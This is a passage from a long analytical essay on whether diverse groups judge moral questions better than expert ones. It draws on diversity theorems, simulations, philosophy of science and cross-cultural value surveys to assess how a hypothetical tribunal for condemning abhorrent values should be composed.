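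Romaniega makes this objection to a lecture in which Page said that a crowd can go badly wrong only if its diversity is small. The equation does not imply that, because a large average error can outweigh a large variance. In one of Romaniega's examples, the variance more than triples while the group's squared error grows more than fortyfold. But Romaniega also quotes Page's book *The Diversity Bonus*, where Page avoids this mistake and warns that choosing the three most diverse people makes even less sense than choosing the three most accurate.

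The theorem adds little about votes. Count a vote to condemn as 1 and a vote to admit as 0, and suppose that a share *q* of the members votes wrongly. The members' average squared error is *q*, the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), and the group's squared error is *q*². Because the variance depends only on *q*, it cannot reduce one group's error more than that of another group with the same share of wrong votes. The group's squared error also doesn't directly measure whether the majority is right. It is 0.20 when four of the nine members are wrong and 0.31 when five are, although only the first tribunal rules correctly.

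*The Crowd Classification Problem* reports that when people exchange numerical estimates before a yes-or-no vote, the vote can become less accurate while the average estimate becomes more accurate. Suppose three members vote to admit any value they score above zero. They score a tolerable value, whose true score is 10, at 1, 1 and −20, so they admit it by two votes to one. After hearing one another's scores, they revise them to −1, −1 and −4. Their average has improved from −6 to −2, but they now vote unanimously to exclude the value. The paper recommends against voting when a group wants accuracy. In this example, though, the first vote was right and both averages were wrongly below zero, because one member's extreme score had lowered the first average.

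### Simulations of two-option choices

None of these theorems establishes how often a diverse group will beat an able one when diversity and ability conflict. Shenghua Luan, Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and Torsten Reimer simulated such conflicts in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*. Their agents judge which of two options scores higher on some measure, such as which of two patches holds more food. They have five clues, and a clue's validity is how often it is right when it distinguishes the options. Able agents check the most valid clue first and base their decision on the first clue that distinguishes the options. The other agents do the same but check the clues in random order, so as a group they use a wider range of clues. Each group then decides by majority vote.

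Even 100 random-order agents did far worse than one able agent when the validities ranged from 0.86 down to 0.54. But when the validities were nearly equal, from 0.71 to 0.67, groups of more than four random-order agents did better than able groups of any size. Adding members to an able group made no difference because its members were identical, the same problem Thompson and Romaniega found in the Hong–Page theorem.

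Luan and his colleagues then removed this uniformity by having each able agent learn the validities from its own sample of 10 to 50 options, so that the agents used different orders. Five such agents beat five random-order agents even when the clues were nearly equal. They lost only when they had studied the whole population of options, because they then all used the same order. This is a better argument for diversity than the first experiment, because these agents were both able and different. A tribunal might look for a similar combination in members who have thought hard about moral questions in separate traditions.

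Random mistakes in reading the clues had a similar effect. They made every agent less accurate, but a moderate number of them made the groups more accurate, because different agents made different mistakes.

Duijf studied small groups that may talk before they decide. In his model, each source of evidence points to the right option with some probability, and each agent sees a few sources and goes with the majority of them. In one example, there are 18 sources, and teams have three agents who see three sources each. Four of the sources are right 60% of the time and the rest 59%. An expert team uses only the best four, so its members share most of their sources. Each expert is right 64.8% of the time, and so is the team's majority. In a team that uses nine different 59% sources, each member is right only 63.4% of the time, but the majority is right 69.6% of the time. If the best four sources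 are instead right 90% of the time and the rest are no better than chance, the experts' majority is right 97.2% of the time, while a diverse team that happens to have none of the good sources is right half the time.

In the main simulations, Duijf used teams of nine agents, with five sources per agent and 13 or 17 sources in all. The reliability of the sources varied by 20 percentage points around an average that he set between 55% and 75%. The expert team was the nine agents with the highest individual scores, and the diverse teams had as little overlap as possible.

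Diverse teams did better than expert teams when the sources were right 70% or 75% of the time on average. Expert teams did better at 55% and 60%, and were usually slightly ahead at 65%. At an average of 55%, some sources were wrong more often than right, and the diverse teams could not avoid using them. When the sources were good, the experts overlapped too much to gain much from voting together. Any two experts disagreed at most a quarter of the time, and a majority vote of the expert team was never more than 1.7 percentage points better than its best member alone.

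Discussion hardly changed which side won, though Duijf had expected it to favour diverse teams. He compared teams that voted on their opinions, teams that pooled their evidence and counted each source once, and teams that counted a source again each time another member mentioned it. The winner was the same under all three methods except with 17 sources at an average of 65%. When the experts counted repetitions, they counted each of their two best sources nine times. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, likewise hold that voting can overcount widespread evidence and that good discussion can reduce this failure. But they also identify four kinds of case in which discussion makes the majority less reliable.

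Duijf applies his results to citizens' assemblies. He estimates that the average voter is right less than 80% of the time, and probably less than 70%. At those levels, experts do better than diverse groups in his model. He concludes that small assemblies should put expertise before diversity if accuracy is the only goal. This is the opposite of Landemore's advice, but it depends on a rough guess about voters, and Duijf says he has not fitted the model to real groups.

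The model also selects its experts by their true reliability, which nobody knows for judgements of what is abhorrent. If a tribunal's founders trusted the wrong authorities, its members would still rely on overlapping sources but would lack the experts' accuracy. In the example with 18 sources, three members who rely on the same four sources, each right 59% of the time, are right only 63.4% of the time, as often as one of them alone.

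## Groups whose members disagree about what is good

Hong and Page's solvers all share one value function. The members of a value tribunal may have different ones, in which case their discussion can keep returning to the same options without settling on one.

Suppose a tribunal is choosing between four draft rules, a to d. Ana thinks c is better than b and knows how to turn b into c. Ben thinks the opposite and knows how to turn c back into b. Neither knows how to get to d. A group in the Hong–Page model stops only where every member is stuck, so if Ana and Ben start from b, they switch between b and c forever. If the chair sets a time limit, the group ends up with the last speaker's preferred draft. If the chair instead ends the discussion at the first reversal, as in Romaniega's theorem about ability, the group keeps whichever draft it started with, and the merits of b and c don't affect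 the result in either case.

Thompson's counterexample contains the same loop, but its b and c have equal scores, so Hong and Page can exclude it by assuming that no two answers tie. If they also assumed that nobody disagrees about values, they would exclude many of the cases that a tribunal exists to hear.

### Tools and preferences

Page knew this problem from his training as a game theorist. Game theorists usually treat diversity as an obstacle, according to Bloomberg View's *Computer models say that diversity helps companies* (2017), because people who want different things have more trouble finding a solution they can all accept. In 1995 Page built a computer model of another kind of diversity, in which solvers differed in how they encoded a problem.

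*The Difference* distinguishes cognitive diversity from diversity of preferences. Cognitive diversity is a difference in tools, and a group can gain from having more tools. Preferences are either instrumental, concerning the means to some outcome, or fundamental, concerning the outcomes themselves. Diverse fundamental preferences, or value diversity, are the ones that cause problems, because no discovery about means will settle a disagreement about outcomes.

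The same vote can come from either kind of preference. A member might support eternal punishment because they think the threat deters cruelty, or because they think the suffering of the wicked is good in itself. Evidence that such threats deter nobody should weaken the first member's support but not the second's. Some disputes fit neither description. Two members might share all their values and agree on everything observable about a digital mind, yet disagree about whether it can be wronged.

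The New Haven neighbours all wanted a safer bridge, and Landemore accepts that differences in values would have hurt their search for a way to stop the muggings. If some had cared more about cost, she writes, the group would first have needed a "meta-consensus" on how to weigh cost against effectiveness. A tribunal would need a similar agreement before it could start improving its drafts, and reaching that agreement might take most of its effort.

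### When disagreement ends the search early

A group can avoid endless loops by changing its draft only when everyone accepts the change. But it may then stop too soon, which is a serious objection to Landemore's argument because it can give experts the advantage again.

Suppose Farah scores drafts by how well they limit suffering, and Goran scores them by how well they protect religious freedom.

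| Draft | Limits suffering | Protects religious freedom |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 20 |
| D | 90 | 40 |
| E | 50 | 50 |

Goran can get from A to B and from C to D, and Farah can get from B to C. If both cared only about suffering, they would go from A to B to C to D and score 90. But C is worse than B by Goran's standard, so he rejects it and they stop at B. Both would prefer D to B, but the only route they know goes through C.

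Two experts who think alike can each go straight from A to E and no further. If everyone cared only about suffering, they would lose to Farah and Goran by 50 to 90. But if the experts' values differ as Farah's and Goran's do, both still accept E, and they win by 50 to 30 on both standards. When members can veto one another's improvements, the result depends more on how far each can get alone, and experts get further.

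The objection is sound, but it depends on there being experts, and it is hard to say who the experts on abhorrent values would be. Farah and Goran could also adopt C provisionally to see where it leads. That would solve their problem here, but a group with dozens of disagreements would have to keep track of dozens of provisional choices, and one wrong choice could lead it away from the best draft.

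The two groups in the example are also easy to compare, because the experts' draft is better by both standards. If one group had finished at C and the other at E, nobody could say which had done better without first deciding how much suffering matters compared with religious freedom.

Landemore responds partly by limiting her claim, granting that representatives must sometimes arbitrate between values that have no common measure. But she thinks discussion can turn some conflicts into shared problems. In an example that she adapts from Jane Mansbridge, who took it from the management theorist Mary Parker Follett, two people in a library disagree about a window. One wants fresh air and the other wants to avoid a draught, so they open a window in the next room. This works because neither of them cared about the window for its own sake. No similar solution could satisfy both someone who wants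 the wicked to suffer for ever and someone who wants nobody to suffer for ever, because their aims themselves conflict.

She also mentions a 2007 deliberative poll in Northern Ireland that successfully brought Protestants and Catholics together despite their deep differences. The poll is good evidence that such people can deliberate together, but it is not evidence that they judge moral questions more accurately than a group from one side would.

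In *Roundtable on Epistemic Democracy and its Critics*, Knight, Landemore and colleagues (2016) debated whether political questions have right answers at all. Landemore assumes that some answers are better than others by a standard independent of the procedure that produces them. She said that how well models like hers would hold up once they included value diversity was an open, empirical question.

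### Agreement about the best and about the worst

Even if there is such a standard, reasonable people may not agree on what it is. Romaniega translates the views of two political philosophers into the terms of the model. John Rawls thought that reasonable people in a free society will hold different conceptions of a good life. In the model, this means that members may have different value functions, but all give the top score to the same answer. Gerald Gaus argued that reasonable people will disagree about justice as well, which means that members share neither the value function nor the best answer.

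Ana and Ben can illustrate the difference, with invented scores.

| Draft | Ana | Ben, if they share a best answer | Ben, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| c | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| d | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The theorem applies to neither case, as Romaniega says, but Rawls's case is much less discouraging. If both members rank d first, a third member who can get from b or c to d will settle the dispute, provided that members speak in random order and the chair allows enough time. If Ben ranks b first instead, he will try to leave d as soon as the group reaches it. A group whose members have different favourites, and can each find their own, never settles on an option.

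However, a tribunal needs agreement only about the worst values, and all three columns rank a last. Gaus allows for some convergence, but only at a very abstract level, which may be too abstract for a ruling. For example, nearly everyone might condemn needless cruelty but disagree about whether eternal punishment is needless.

### Recognising a better moral answer

Members who share a standard must also be able to tell when an answer meets it. Landemore uses the term "oracle" for whatever tells them this, which could be a machine, a person or an inner intuition.

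A group's success depends heavily on the oracle. Suppose a group compares two answers, picks the better one with probability *r*, and always goes with its latest verdict. However often it returns to the question, its chance of ending with the better answer is *r*. Diverse members may think of the better answer sooner, but once the group has both answers, its chance of choosing the better one depends only on *r*. For the logic puzzle Landemore uses as an example, *r* is about 0.95. For a moral question it could be close to 0.5, or lower. When a tribunal can only admit or exclude a value, it has both answers from the start, so diverse members can help only by raising *r*, for instance by mentioning a consideration the others had missed.

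For moral claims, one candidate for the oracle is what Rawls called considered convictions, the judgements people make when nothing is likely to be distorting their thinking. His examples are that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. He treated such convictions as provisional fixed points against which people can test their principles. They would serve a tribunal well in cases that closely resemble slavery or religious persecution, but would help less with digital minds, about which few people have had time to form convictions.

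Landemore says that moral claims are harder to test against the world than the factual side of a policy. Abolishing slavery clearly increased human happiness, yet someone could ask why happiness should be the criterion. As another candidate, she suggests looking for convergence on "hyper-norms", which are norms spreading among nations, such as human rights and the abolition of torture. This has some appeal because people who start from different traditions and arrive at the same norm may have found good reasons for it. But norms also spread through conquest, trade and imitation, and acceptance of slavery was once widespread too. Convergence may also come too late for the tribunal, perhaps centuries after it has to rule.

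Consistency is a more modest test that members can apply immediately. If someone condemns ten years of torture but approves of torture without end, the others can point out the conflict. They don't need a shared standard to do this, because they are applying the member's own. The test's weakness is that the member can resolve the conflict either way, and could decide that ten years of torture is acceptable.

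Gunn (2014), in *Democracy and Epistocracy*, raises a problem for all these tests by arguing that Landemore pays too little attention to where citizens' beliefs and ideas come from. If nine members learned what counts as cruelty from the same schools and newspapers, they may all recognise the same answer as better and all be wrong. A culturally mixed tribunal might suffer less from this correlated error in the standard itself.

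Benson, who objected to the oracle, tries to do without it. His model relies on diminishing returns to each cognitive type, so each additional person who thinks like the existing members adds less, and someone who thinks differently may add more. He finds that the model supports deliberation among randomly selected citizens, even on complex problems. But he concludes that diversity alone is not enough to establish that such deliberation is better than every non-democratic alternative.

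### What would make a ruling correct

The case for a mixed tribunal also depends on what moral judgements are about. According to moral realists, some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. If so, there is one true value function, and people who disagree have different estimates of it. One tribunal can then judge more accurately than another. Daniel Viehoff made a similar point on the 2016 panel when he said that we can ask how reliable a procedure is without supposing that anyone fully grasps the moral truth.

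Realism does not make the Hong–Page theorem apply, though, because solvers in the model must be able to see the scores, and realism only says that the scores exist. Ana and Ben will go round in circles just as long if one of them is mistaken. Realism fits better with the theorems about voting and averaging, which allow for error. Those theorems favour a mixed tribunal if its members' moral errors are less correlated and they are not much less accurate individually. Nobody can check either condition directly without already knowing some of the moral truth.

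Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standard, such as that of a particular society. For a tribunal that serves one society, this weakens the case for cultural diversity. If the question is what Danish standards condemn, nine Danes will probably know better than one Dane and eight foreigners, though outsiders might still notice where Danes fail to live up to their own standards. A tribunal that serves many societies has no single standard to apply, but it can ask whether a value is intolerable by the standards of every society it serves. It then needs members who know each of those standards, so the case for cultural diversity becomes strong again. However, this test protects any value that at least one of the societies tolerates.

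A third possibility is that a ruling is correct if everyone affected would accept it after careful reflection. Diverse members then contribute more directly, because their own responses are evidence. If a Sikh member cannot accept a ruling, however long she thinks about it, her refusal is evidence that the ruling fails the test. Jack Knight, who also took part in the panel, holds a related view. As a pragmatist, he prefers to think of truth as a convergence of beliefs over time, which he considers easier to study than an objective moral truth.

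But people who want eternal punishment are among those affected, and some of them might reject any ruling against it even after reflection. A test that counts their objections could then never exclude that value. Rawls avoids this problem by counting only reasonable people, but then someone has to decide who is reasonable.

The political theorist Nadia Urbinati, another member of the panel, rejects the search for an outside standard. She argues that the great merit of democracy is that people can revise any decision, and that a decision is unjust if it destroys the equal liberty on which the procedure depends. A tribunal could adapt this into a narrow test that excludes any value whose holders would use their share to end everyone else's power to revise decisions. The test would rule out a plan for permanent dictatorship, but not cruelty to animals, because animals never had that power.

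### Seats for people with abhorrent values

If diverse outlooks improve judgement, it seems that the tribunal should include people who hold the values it may condemn. Philosophers of science have already had a version of this argument. Helen Longino holds that objectivity belongs to communities rather than to individual scientists, and that it requires four conditions:

- The community provides recognised venues for criticism.
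- Its members respond to criticism, and their beliefs change over time as a result. Longino calls this "uptake".
- It has public standards to which critics can appeal.
- Its members have equal intellectual authority, tempered by differences in ability.

Longino adds that communities must cultivate dissenting voices, not just avoid ignoring them. Many philosophers have used her account to argue for including women and racial minorities in science. But Hicks's *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values* explains that the argument does not seem to apply only to groups that science has wrongly excluded. It also appears to require communities to cultivate racist and sexist scientists, even Nazi race scientists. Hicks calls this the problem of pernicious diversity.

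The usual reply is that racist scientists have failed at uptake, meaning they have not answered the criticisms of their work, so the community may push them to the margins. Hicks objects that establishing who has failed to answer whom takes a lot of time and specialist knowledge. Researchers who attribute racial inequalities to genes say that their opponents are the ones who ignore criticism, so the reply leads to a long technical dispute. More importantly, Hicks thinks the reply gives the wrong reason for marginalizing racist scientists. It implies that the main trouble with them is that they get in the way of knowledge, when the main objection is moral.

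The second fault would be especially serious in a tribunal. An advocate of eternal punishment might read every objection, concede several points and revise the details of the proposal, and so do better on uptake than many decent people who refuse to discuss the subject.

The philosopher Kristina Rolin relies instead on the condition of equal authority. Racist ideologies deny some people's intellectual authority because of who they are, so a community committed to equal authority need not tolerate them. This would justify keeping white supremacists off a mixed tribunal, since they could not treat their colleagues as equals, but not keeping off someone who treats every colleague with respect and wants eternal torment only for unrepentant murderers.

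Hicks's own answer is that "the problem with Nazis is that they are Nazis". In Hicks's view, odious moral views are enough reason to marginalise someone, whatever effect their presence has on knowledge. Hicks bases this on relational equality, Elizabeth Anderson's ideal of a society in which people relate to one another as moral equals. The ideal is controversial, so adopting it means giving up neutrality between values. Hicks replies that neutrality is controversial too, because a community that admits everyone on the same terms is making a moral choice to put formal equality above relational equality.

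Funders and journals can marginalise research without banning it. Hicks proposes that they demand stronger justification for research the more harm it could do. In 2023, a group of supporters and critics of behavioural genetics made a similar recommendation, that nobody should conduct, fund or publish research comparing racial or ethnic groups on socially sensitive traits unless there is a compelling justification. Even the members who regarded scientific inquiry as an absolute freedom agreed.

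This seems a good answer for science. A genetics department can exclude Nazis on moral grounds because it studies genes and can rely on others' judgment that Nazism is wrong. A value tribunal cannot do this so easily, because its job is to decide which values are odious. Whoever chooses its members on Hicks's principle must already have the list of abhorrent values that the tribunal is supposed to produce. Hicks sets aside the question of who decides which values are right and hopes that consensus can emerge as it does in science, with no group in an unambiguously privileged position.

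If the founders admit only people who condemn a certain value, the tribunal's unanimous condemnation of that value is no evidence against it. The tribunal is also unlikely to correct a mistake on the founders' list. John Locke, a leading early defender of religious toleration, thought that atheists should not be tolerated because promises and oaths could not bind them. A tribunal that he had screened would have been diverse in many ways, but it would have wrongly excluded atheism every time.

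### Voting rules, witnesses and recusal

The founders could rely on the voting rule instead of screening. Suppose 12% of the population want eternal punishment, about the share in the survey described at the beginning, and everyone else would vote to exclude it. If a randomly drawn panel of nine needs six votes to exclude it, supporters could block exclusion only if they held at least four seats, which would happen in 1.6% of draws. Under a unanimity rule, a single supporter could block it, and 68% of panels would have at least one. A moderate threshold therefore works well against abhorrent values only when they are rare. If 40% of the population held such a value, they could block its exclusion on 52% of panels. Landemore suggests constitutional checks and a second chamber, not chosen by lot, as protection against a bad draw, but these only help if whoever wrote the constitution or chose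 the chamber judged better.

Another option is to hear people with suspect values as witnesses without making them judges. In the deliberative polls that Landemore describes, participants question panels of experts, but the experts have no vote. A tribunal could question advocates of eternal punishment in the same way. It would get their arguments and their knowledge of the tradition, which are tools in Page's sense, without counting their fundamental preferences in the vote. It could also hear from people who once held the value and gave it up, since they may know the tradition just as well.

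This makes the circle less harmful, because someone the founders wrongly kept off the tribunal can still persuade its members. The circle remains, though, because someone must still choose the judges, and the judges still need a standard. A witness for an unfamiliar but harmless value might persuade nobody on a panel whose members all find that value disgusting.

The tribunal could go further and require members to step aside in particular cases, as courts do when a judge has a stake in the outcome. Anyone who holds the value in question would testify instead of voting, and so would anyone who had petitioned to exclude it. The same rule would apply to harmless and monstrous values, so nobody would have to decide whether a value was harmless or monstrous before choosing the panel. The rule cannot work for very common values, since a panel ruling on belief in God would lose most of its members.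 People could also abuse it by filing a petition against a value that three members hold in order to remove those three from the vote. Drawing substitutes by lot would make this less rewarding, but nobody who holds the challenged value would be able to vote for it.

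## Surveys on whether background predicts moral judgement

A recusal rule determines who must step aside in a particular case, but someone still has to choose the tribunal's nine members. People often propose choosing them for diversity of nationality, sex or religion. This makes the tribunal more accurate only if people of different backgrounds judge moral questions differently, which surveys can partly test.

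Steel and colleagues distinguish egalitarian diversity (an even spread), representative diversity (a match with a population) and normic diversity (departure from the dominant group). Each kind, or a hybrid of them, would fill a tribunal differently. Suppose a country is 66% Christian, 22% secular, 11% Muslim and 1% Sikh. The tribunal's nine seats could go as follows.

| Meaning of diversity | Christian | Secular | Muslim | Sikh |
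|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Egalitarian | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Normic, with Christians as the norm | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Representative, with at least one seat for every group | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A group of nine Sikhs would satisfy the normic meaning just as well, since it doesn't require members to differ from one another. Organisers in British Columbia used an approach like the one in the last row when they recruited citizens to discuss a store of human tissue for research. The group roughly matched the census, but the organisers reserved at least two places each for First Nations people and for people with genetic or chronic disabilities, whom the policy might affect more than others.

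If cremation is again abhorrent to only one tradition, here the Christians, and a ban takes six votes, only the representative tribunal bans it. If religion did not affect people's verdicts, all four tribunals would be equally likely to ban cremation, and choosing between them would make no difference to accuracy.

### Variation between and within countries

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three sets of data on what people consider important. One covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries. The other two were representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries, which they say refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relatedness and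 competence. Only conformity appeared to be shared within cultures but not across them.

People might agree that freedom matters and still mean different things by it. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018) tested this by asking people in different countries for examples of values. In most cases the examples varied more within countries than between them, and people could reliably match most examples from another country to the right value.

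Both studies concern what people value, but a tribunal asks what they cannot tolerate, and countries differ more on that, at least over sex, family and death. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed 40 questions that the World Values Survey put to 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Country averages moved apart on 27 of the questions, most of all on whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are justifiable, and on whether children should learn obedience. The spread between countries grew by 141% for homosexuality and by 61% for euthanasia.

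On a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1, Australians' average rating of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74 between their first and last surveys, while Pakistanis' rose only from 0.10 to 0.15. The share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia but rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

These findings are compatible with Fischer and Schwartz's, because country averages can move apart while most disagreement remains within countries. Obedience is also close to conformity, the one value on which Fischer and Schwartz found that cultures differ. Among 33 countries with data for all three decades, Jackson and Medvedev found that values were more distinctive in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but found no significant change in distinctiveness after that.

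A tribunal that wants cultural diversity should therefore consider which countries its members come from, not only how many. Countries of similar wealth have the most similar values, and the link between being neighbours and sharing values roughly doubled over the period. Nine members from nine rich Western countries would add much less variety than the number of countries suggests. Steel and colleagues account for this by weighting for similarity, so that a group counts as less diverse when its categories are close to one another.

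### What nearly all societies condemn, and what only some do

The most widely shared moral judgements seem to concern cooperation. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) examined moral judgements of seven kinds of behaviour in 60 societies: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. They predicted that people would consider all seven good wherever they occur, and the judgements they found were almost always positive.

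If people everywhere praise these things, they probably also condemn betraying relatives or stealing from neighbours. Choosing a tribunal's members from different backgrounds would then not change its judgements in such cases. But the list leaves harder questions open, because it also covers raiding another group to help one's own and a slave's deference to a master. Agreeing that loyalty is good doesn't settle who deserves it, or what to do when it conflicts with an outsider's welfare.

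Societies also differ in how much weight they give a wrongdoer's intentions when judging an act that everyone agrees was harmful. Barrett, Bolyanatz, Crittenden and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, used one method to measure this in eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers and herders, and in two Western ones, one urban and one rural. They found substantial variation, and report that in some cases intentions played no role at all.

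According to Live Science's *Right or Wrong?*, the study had 322 participants, or about 32 per society, so the figure for any one society is rough. Dan Sperber, in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, argues that the study has many serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses. The difference between societies may also be one of degree. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere judge by actions and outcomes alone in some contexts. Western law does this when it fines a shop for selling alcohol to a child whom the cashier honestly mistook for an adult. Even so, such a difference could help a tribunal judge a community whose way of life causes great suffering that nobody intends, because a tribunal member who cares mostly about outcomes may object to suffering that the others would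 excuse.

*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015) reports that people in many societies condemn a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of it. A mixed tribunal might partly correct for this, since a practice that is remote for most members may be local for one of them. It could not do so for harms in the distant future or in other galaxies, which are remote for everyone.

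*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the largest cross-cultural study, collected 39.61 million decisions through an online game in which players chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. All else being equal, players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old. They also strongly preferred to spare humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

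492,921 players answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these six traits shifted any of the nine preferences in the study by as much as 0.1. For example, men were 0.06 less inclined than women to spare female characters, but both sexes preferred to spare them. No trait reversed any preference, so a panel of men and a panel of women would tend to prefer the same options.

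Nationality made more difference. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into clusters they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster, which is largely Latin American. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States on the World Values Survey, the more its players' choices differed from those of American players, with a correlation of 0.49. The clusters may look further apart than they are, because Awad and colleagues standardised the scores before sorting, and a country's standardised score can be unusual even when the absolute difference is small.

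### People who label offensive and harmful text

Averages for whole countries are weak evidence of whether a particular Indonesian or a particular woman will bring a different view to a panel. Better evidence comes from studies in which many people judge the same texts, usually to train or test AI systems.

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests someone might make of an AI system. The raters' traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed traits to act in combination. These traits included psychological ones, such as empathy and moral outlook, so demographic traits alone would explain no more than these amounts. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion dropped out of the simpler analysis, although race and sexual orientation slightly affected how much weight raters gave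 to harm to children.

Li and colleagues point out that traits could never have explained much of the total variation, because most of it came from some requests being worse than others. A tribunal's members all rule on the same case, so the more relevant figure is how much of the disagreement over a single text depends on who is judging it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured how much raters' backgrounds explained their disagreements in three collections of ratings. A single demographic trait explained at most 6.2% of the disagreement in a collection with raters from 21 countries, and at most 1.7% and 2.6% in the other two. Pairs of raters agreed 63–71% of the time, and pairs from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups. A nine-member panel contains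 36 pairs, so drawing its members from nine groups instead of one would add at most about one disagreeing pair.

A person's past judgements predict their other judgements much better than demographic details do. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, who had judged texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. Adding a rater's age, gender, race and education barely improved the model's predictions for people who were not in the training data. For people who were, adding an identifying number helped far more than adding the demographic details. Those details mainly helped with raters who had an unusual combination of traits, and Orlikowski and colleagues think the combination then acted as an identifying number.

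Orlikowski and colleagues cite research suggesting that demographic traits affect judgements most when the case concerns the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ raters judge homophobic text. This supports choosing some members to suit the particular case, as Landemore allows, more than it supports a fixed demographic quota.

Ratings of offensive text also test moral judgement mostly on mild questions. Few of these raters were deciding whether anyone should lose a share of the world's resources, and Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests. Background might predict judgements about eternal punishment better or worse than it predicts judgements about a rude comment.

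### When a small effect changes the ruling

A trait that explains only 6% of disagreement can still change what a panel decides. Suppose the public is evenly split on whether to condemn a value, and the trait divides people into two groups of equal size. If 37.5% of one group and 62.5% of the other would condemn the value, the trait explains about 6.2% of the variation in verdicts. A panel of nine drawn from the more lenient group would then condemn it by majority 22% of the time, compared with 78% for a panel of nine from the stricter group. If the trait explained only 1.7% of the variation, the figures would be 34% and 66%.

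The effect grows because individual quirks tend to cancel out in a group, while shared tendencies do not. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave AI models the raters' demographic details. This did little to improve predictions about individuals, but it clearly improved some estimates of how groups, and the raters as a whole, would judge a text.

This weakens the case for token seats, because in the example, replacing one lenient member with one from the stricter group adds only a quarter of a vote to condemn, on average. It also strengthens the case against a uniform panel, because drawing all nine members from one group makes the ruling depend heavily on which group it was. However, the example uses the largest effect Wang and colleagues found, and most traits in their data explained less.

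### Members with the same schooling

The people who sit on international bodies are rarely typical of their countries. They tend to be jurists, diplomats and academics, many of whom come from the same social class and attended the same few universities. Jackson and Medvedev mention an analysis which found that people with more education are culturally closer to the United States, across the world. The analysis doesn't establish that schooling changed their values, but whatever the cause, a tribunal that recruits only the highly educated will have members who are culturally closer to the United States.

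Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the public in one country and 20% in another would tolerate a certain way of life, a gap of 60 points. If 85% of senior lawyers in the first country and 70% in the second would tolerate it, the lawyers differ by only 15 points. A panel of lawyers from the two countries would look culturally diverse but contain little of the disagreement that was the reason for wanting cultural diversity. It would also be more lenient than the second country's public. *PluriHarms* found a hint of such leniency, as its more educated raters gave lower ratings of harm.

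The same kind of selection affects the surveys. Fischer and Schwartz's data from 67 countries came from students and teachers, although their representative samples gave similar results. Awad and colleagues say their players resemble the internet-connected, tech-savvy public, and Jackson and Medvedev warn that the World Values Survey may miss Indigenous people. Farmers in two countries may therefore disagree more than these studies suggest.

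Founders could avoid the problem by drawing members by lot within each country, or by reserving seats for people without a degree. They could also give candidates a set of trial cases and choose people whose answers differ. The findings of Orlikowski and colleagues suggest this would work better than choosing by age, sex or race. But candidates might disguise their views to win a seat, and an unusual answer may be wrong, as with the averaged estimates.

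### Whose judgement is right

In the example of the lenient and strict groups, a panel with members from both would condemn the value about half the time. If the value is tolerable, the mixed panel does worse than one drawn only from the lenient group and better than one drawn only from the strict group. If the value is abhorrent, the order reverses. A survey can measure how far apart the groups are, but it can't show which is mistaken, and so it can't show whether mixing them would help.

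In 2017 a German ethics commission ruled that self-driving cars must not choose victims by personal features such as age. In the Moral Machine experiment, players in every demographic group that Awad and colleagues compared preferred to spare the young. If the commission was right, typical players shared a correlated error on a global scale, and no demographic mixture of them would have corrected it. But the commission may have been wrong instead. The experiment's 39.61 million decisions cannot settle which was right, and neither could a larger sample.

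Surveys may also miss differences that would help a group judge better. A Sikh and a secular Dane might both condemn a petition for eternal punishment, the Sikh because she thinks no human may pass final judgement on another, and the Dane because he thinks the suffering would achieve nothing. A survey that records only verdicts would count their answers as identical. But their reasons could lead them to opposite conclusions about a thousand-year punishment that did deter crime, and if they discussed it, each might raise a consideration that the other had overlooked.

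## Experiments and meta-analyses on diverse teams

An experiment, unlike a survey, can show which of two groups judges more accurately if the task has a known answer. Researchers have compared mixed and uniform groups at guessing quantities, pricing shares and doing many kinds of paid work, where profits or match results give at least a rough measure of success.

### Crowds that average their guesses

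Krause, James and colleagues (2011), in *Swarm intelligence in humans*, tested whether real people show the effect that Hong and Page found in simulated solvers. In one task, visitors to a science museum guessed how many marbles were in a jar. More than 2,000 people took part, according to the University of Bath's *Study finds that diversity can trump ability*, and the average guess of random groups with more than 40 members was better than the best quarter of individual guesses.

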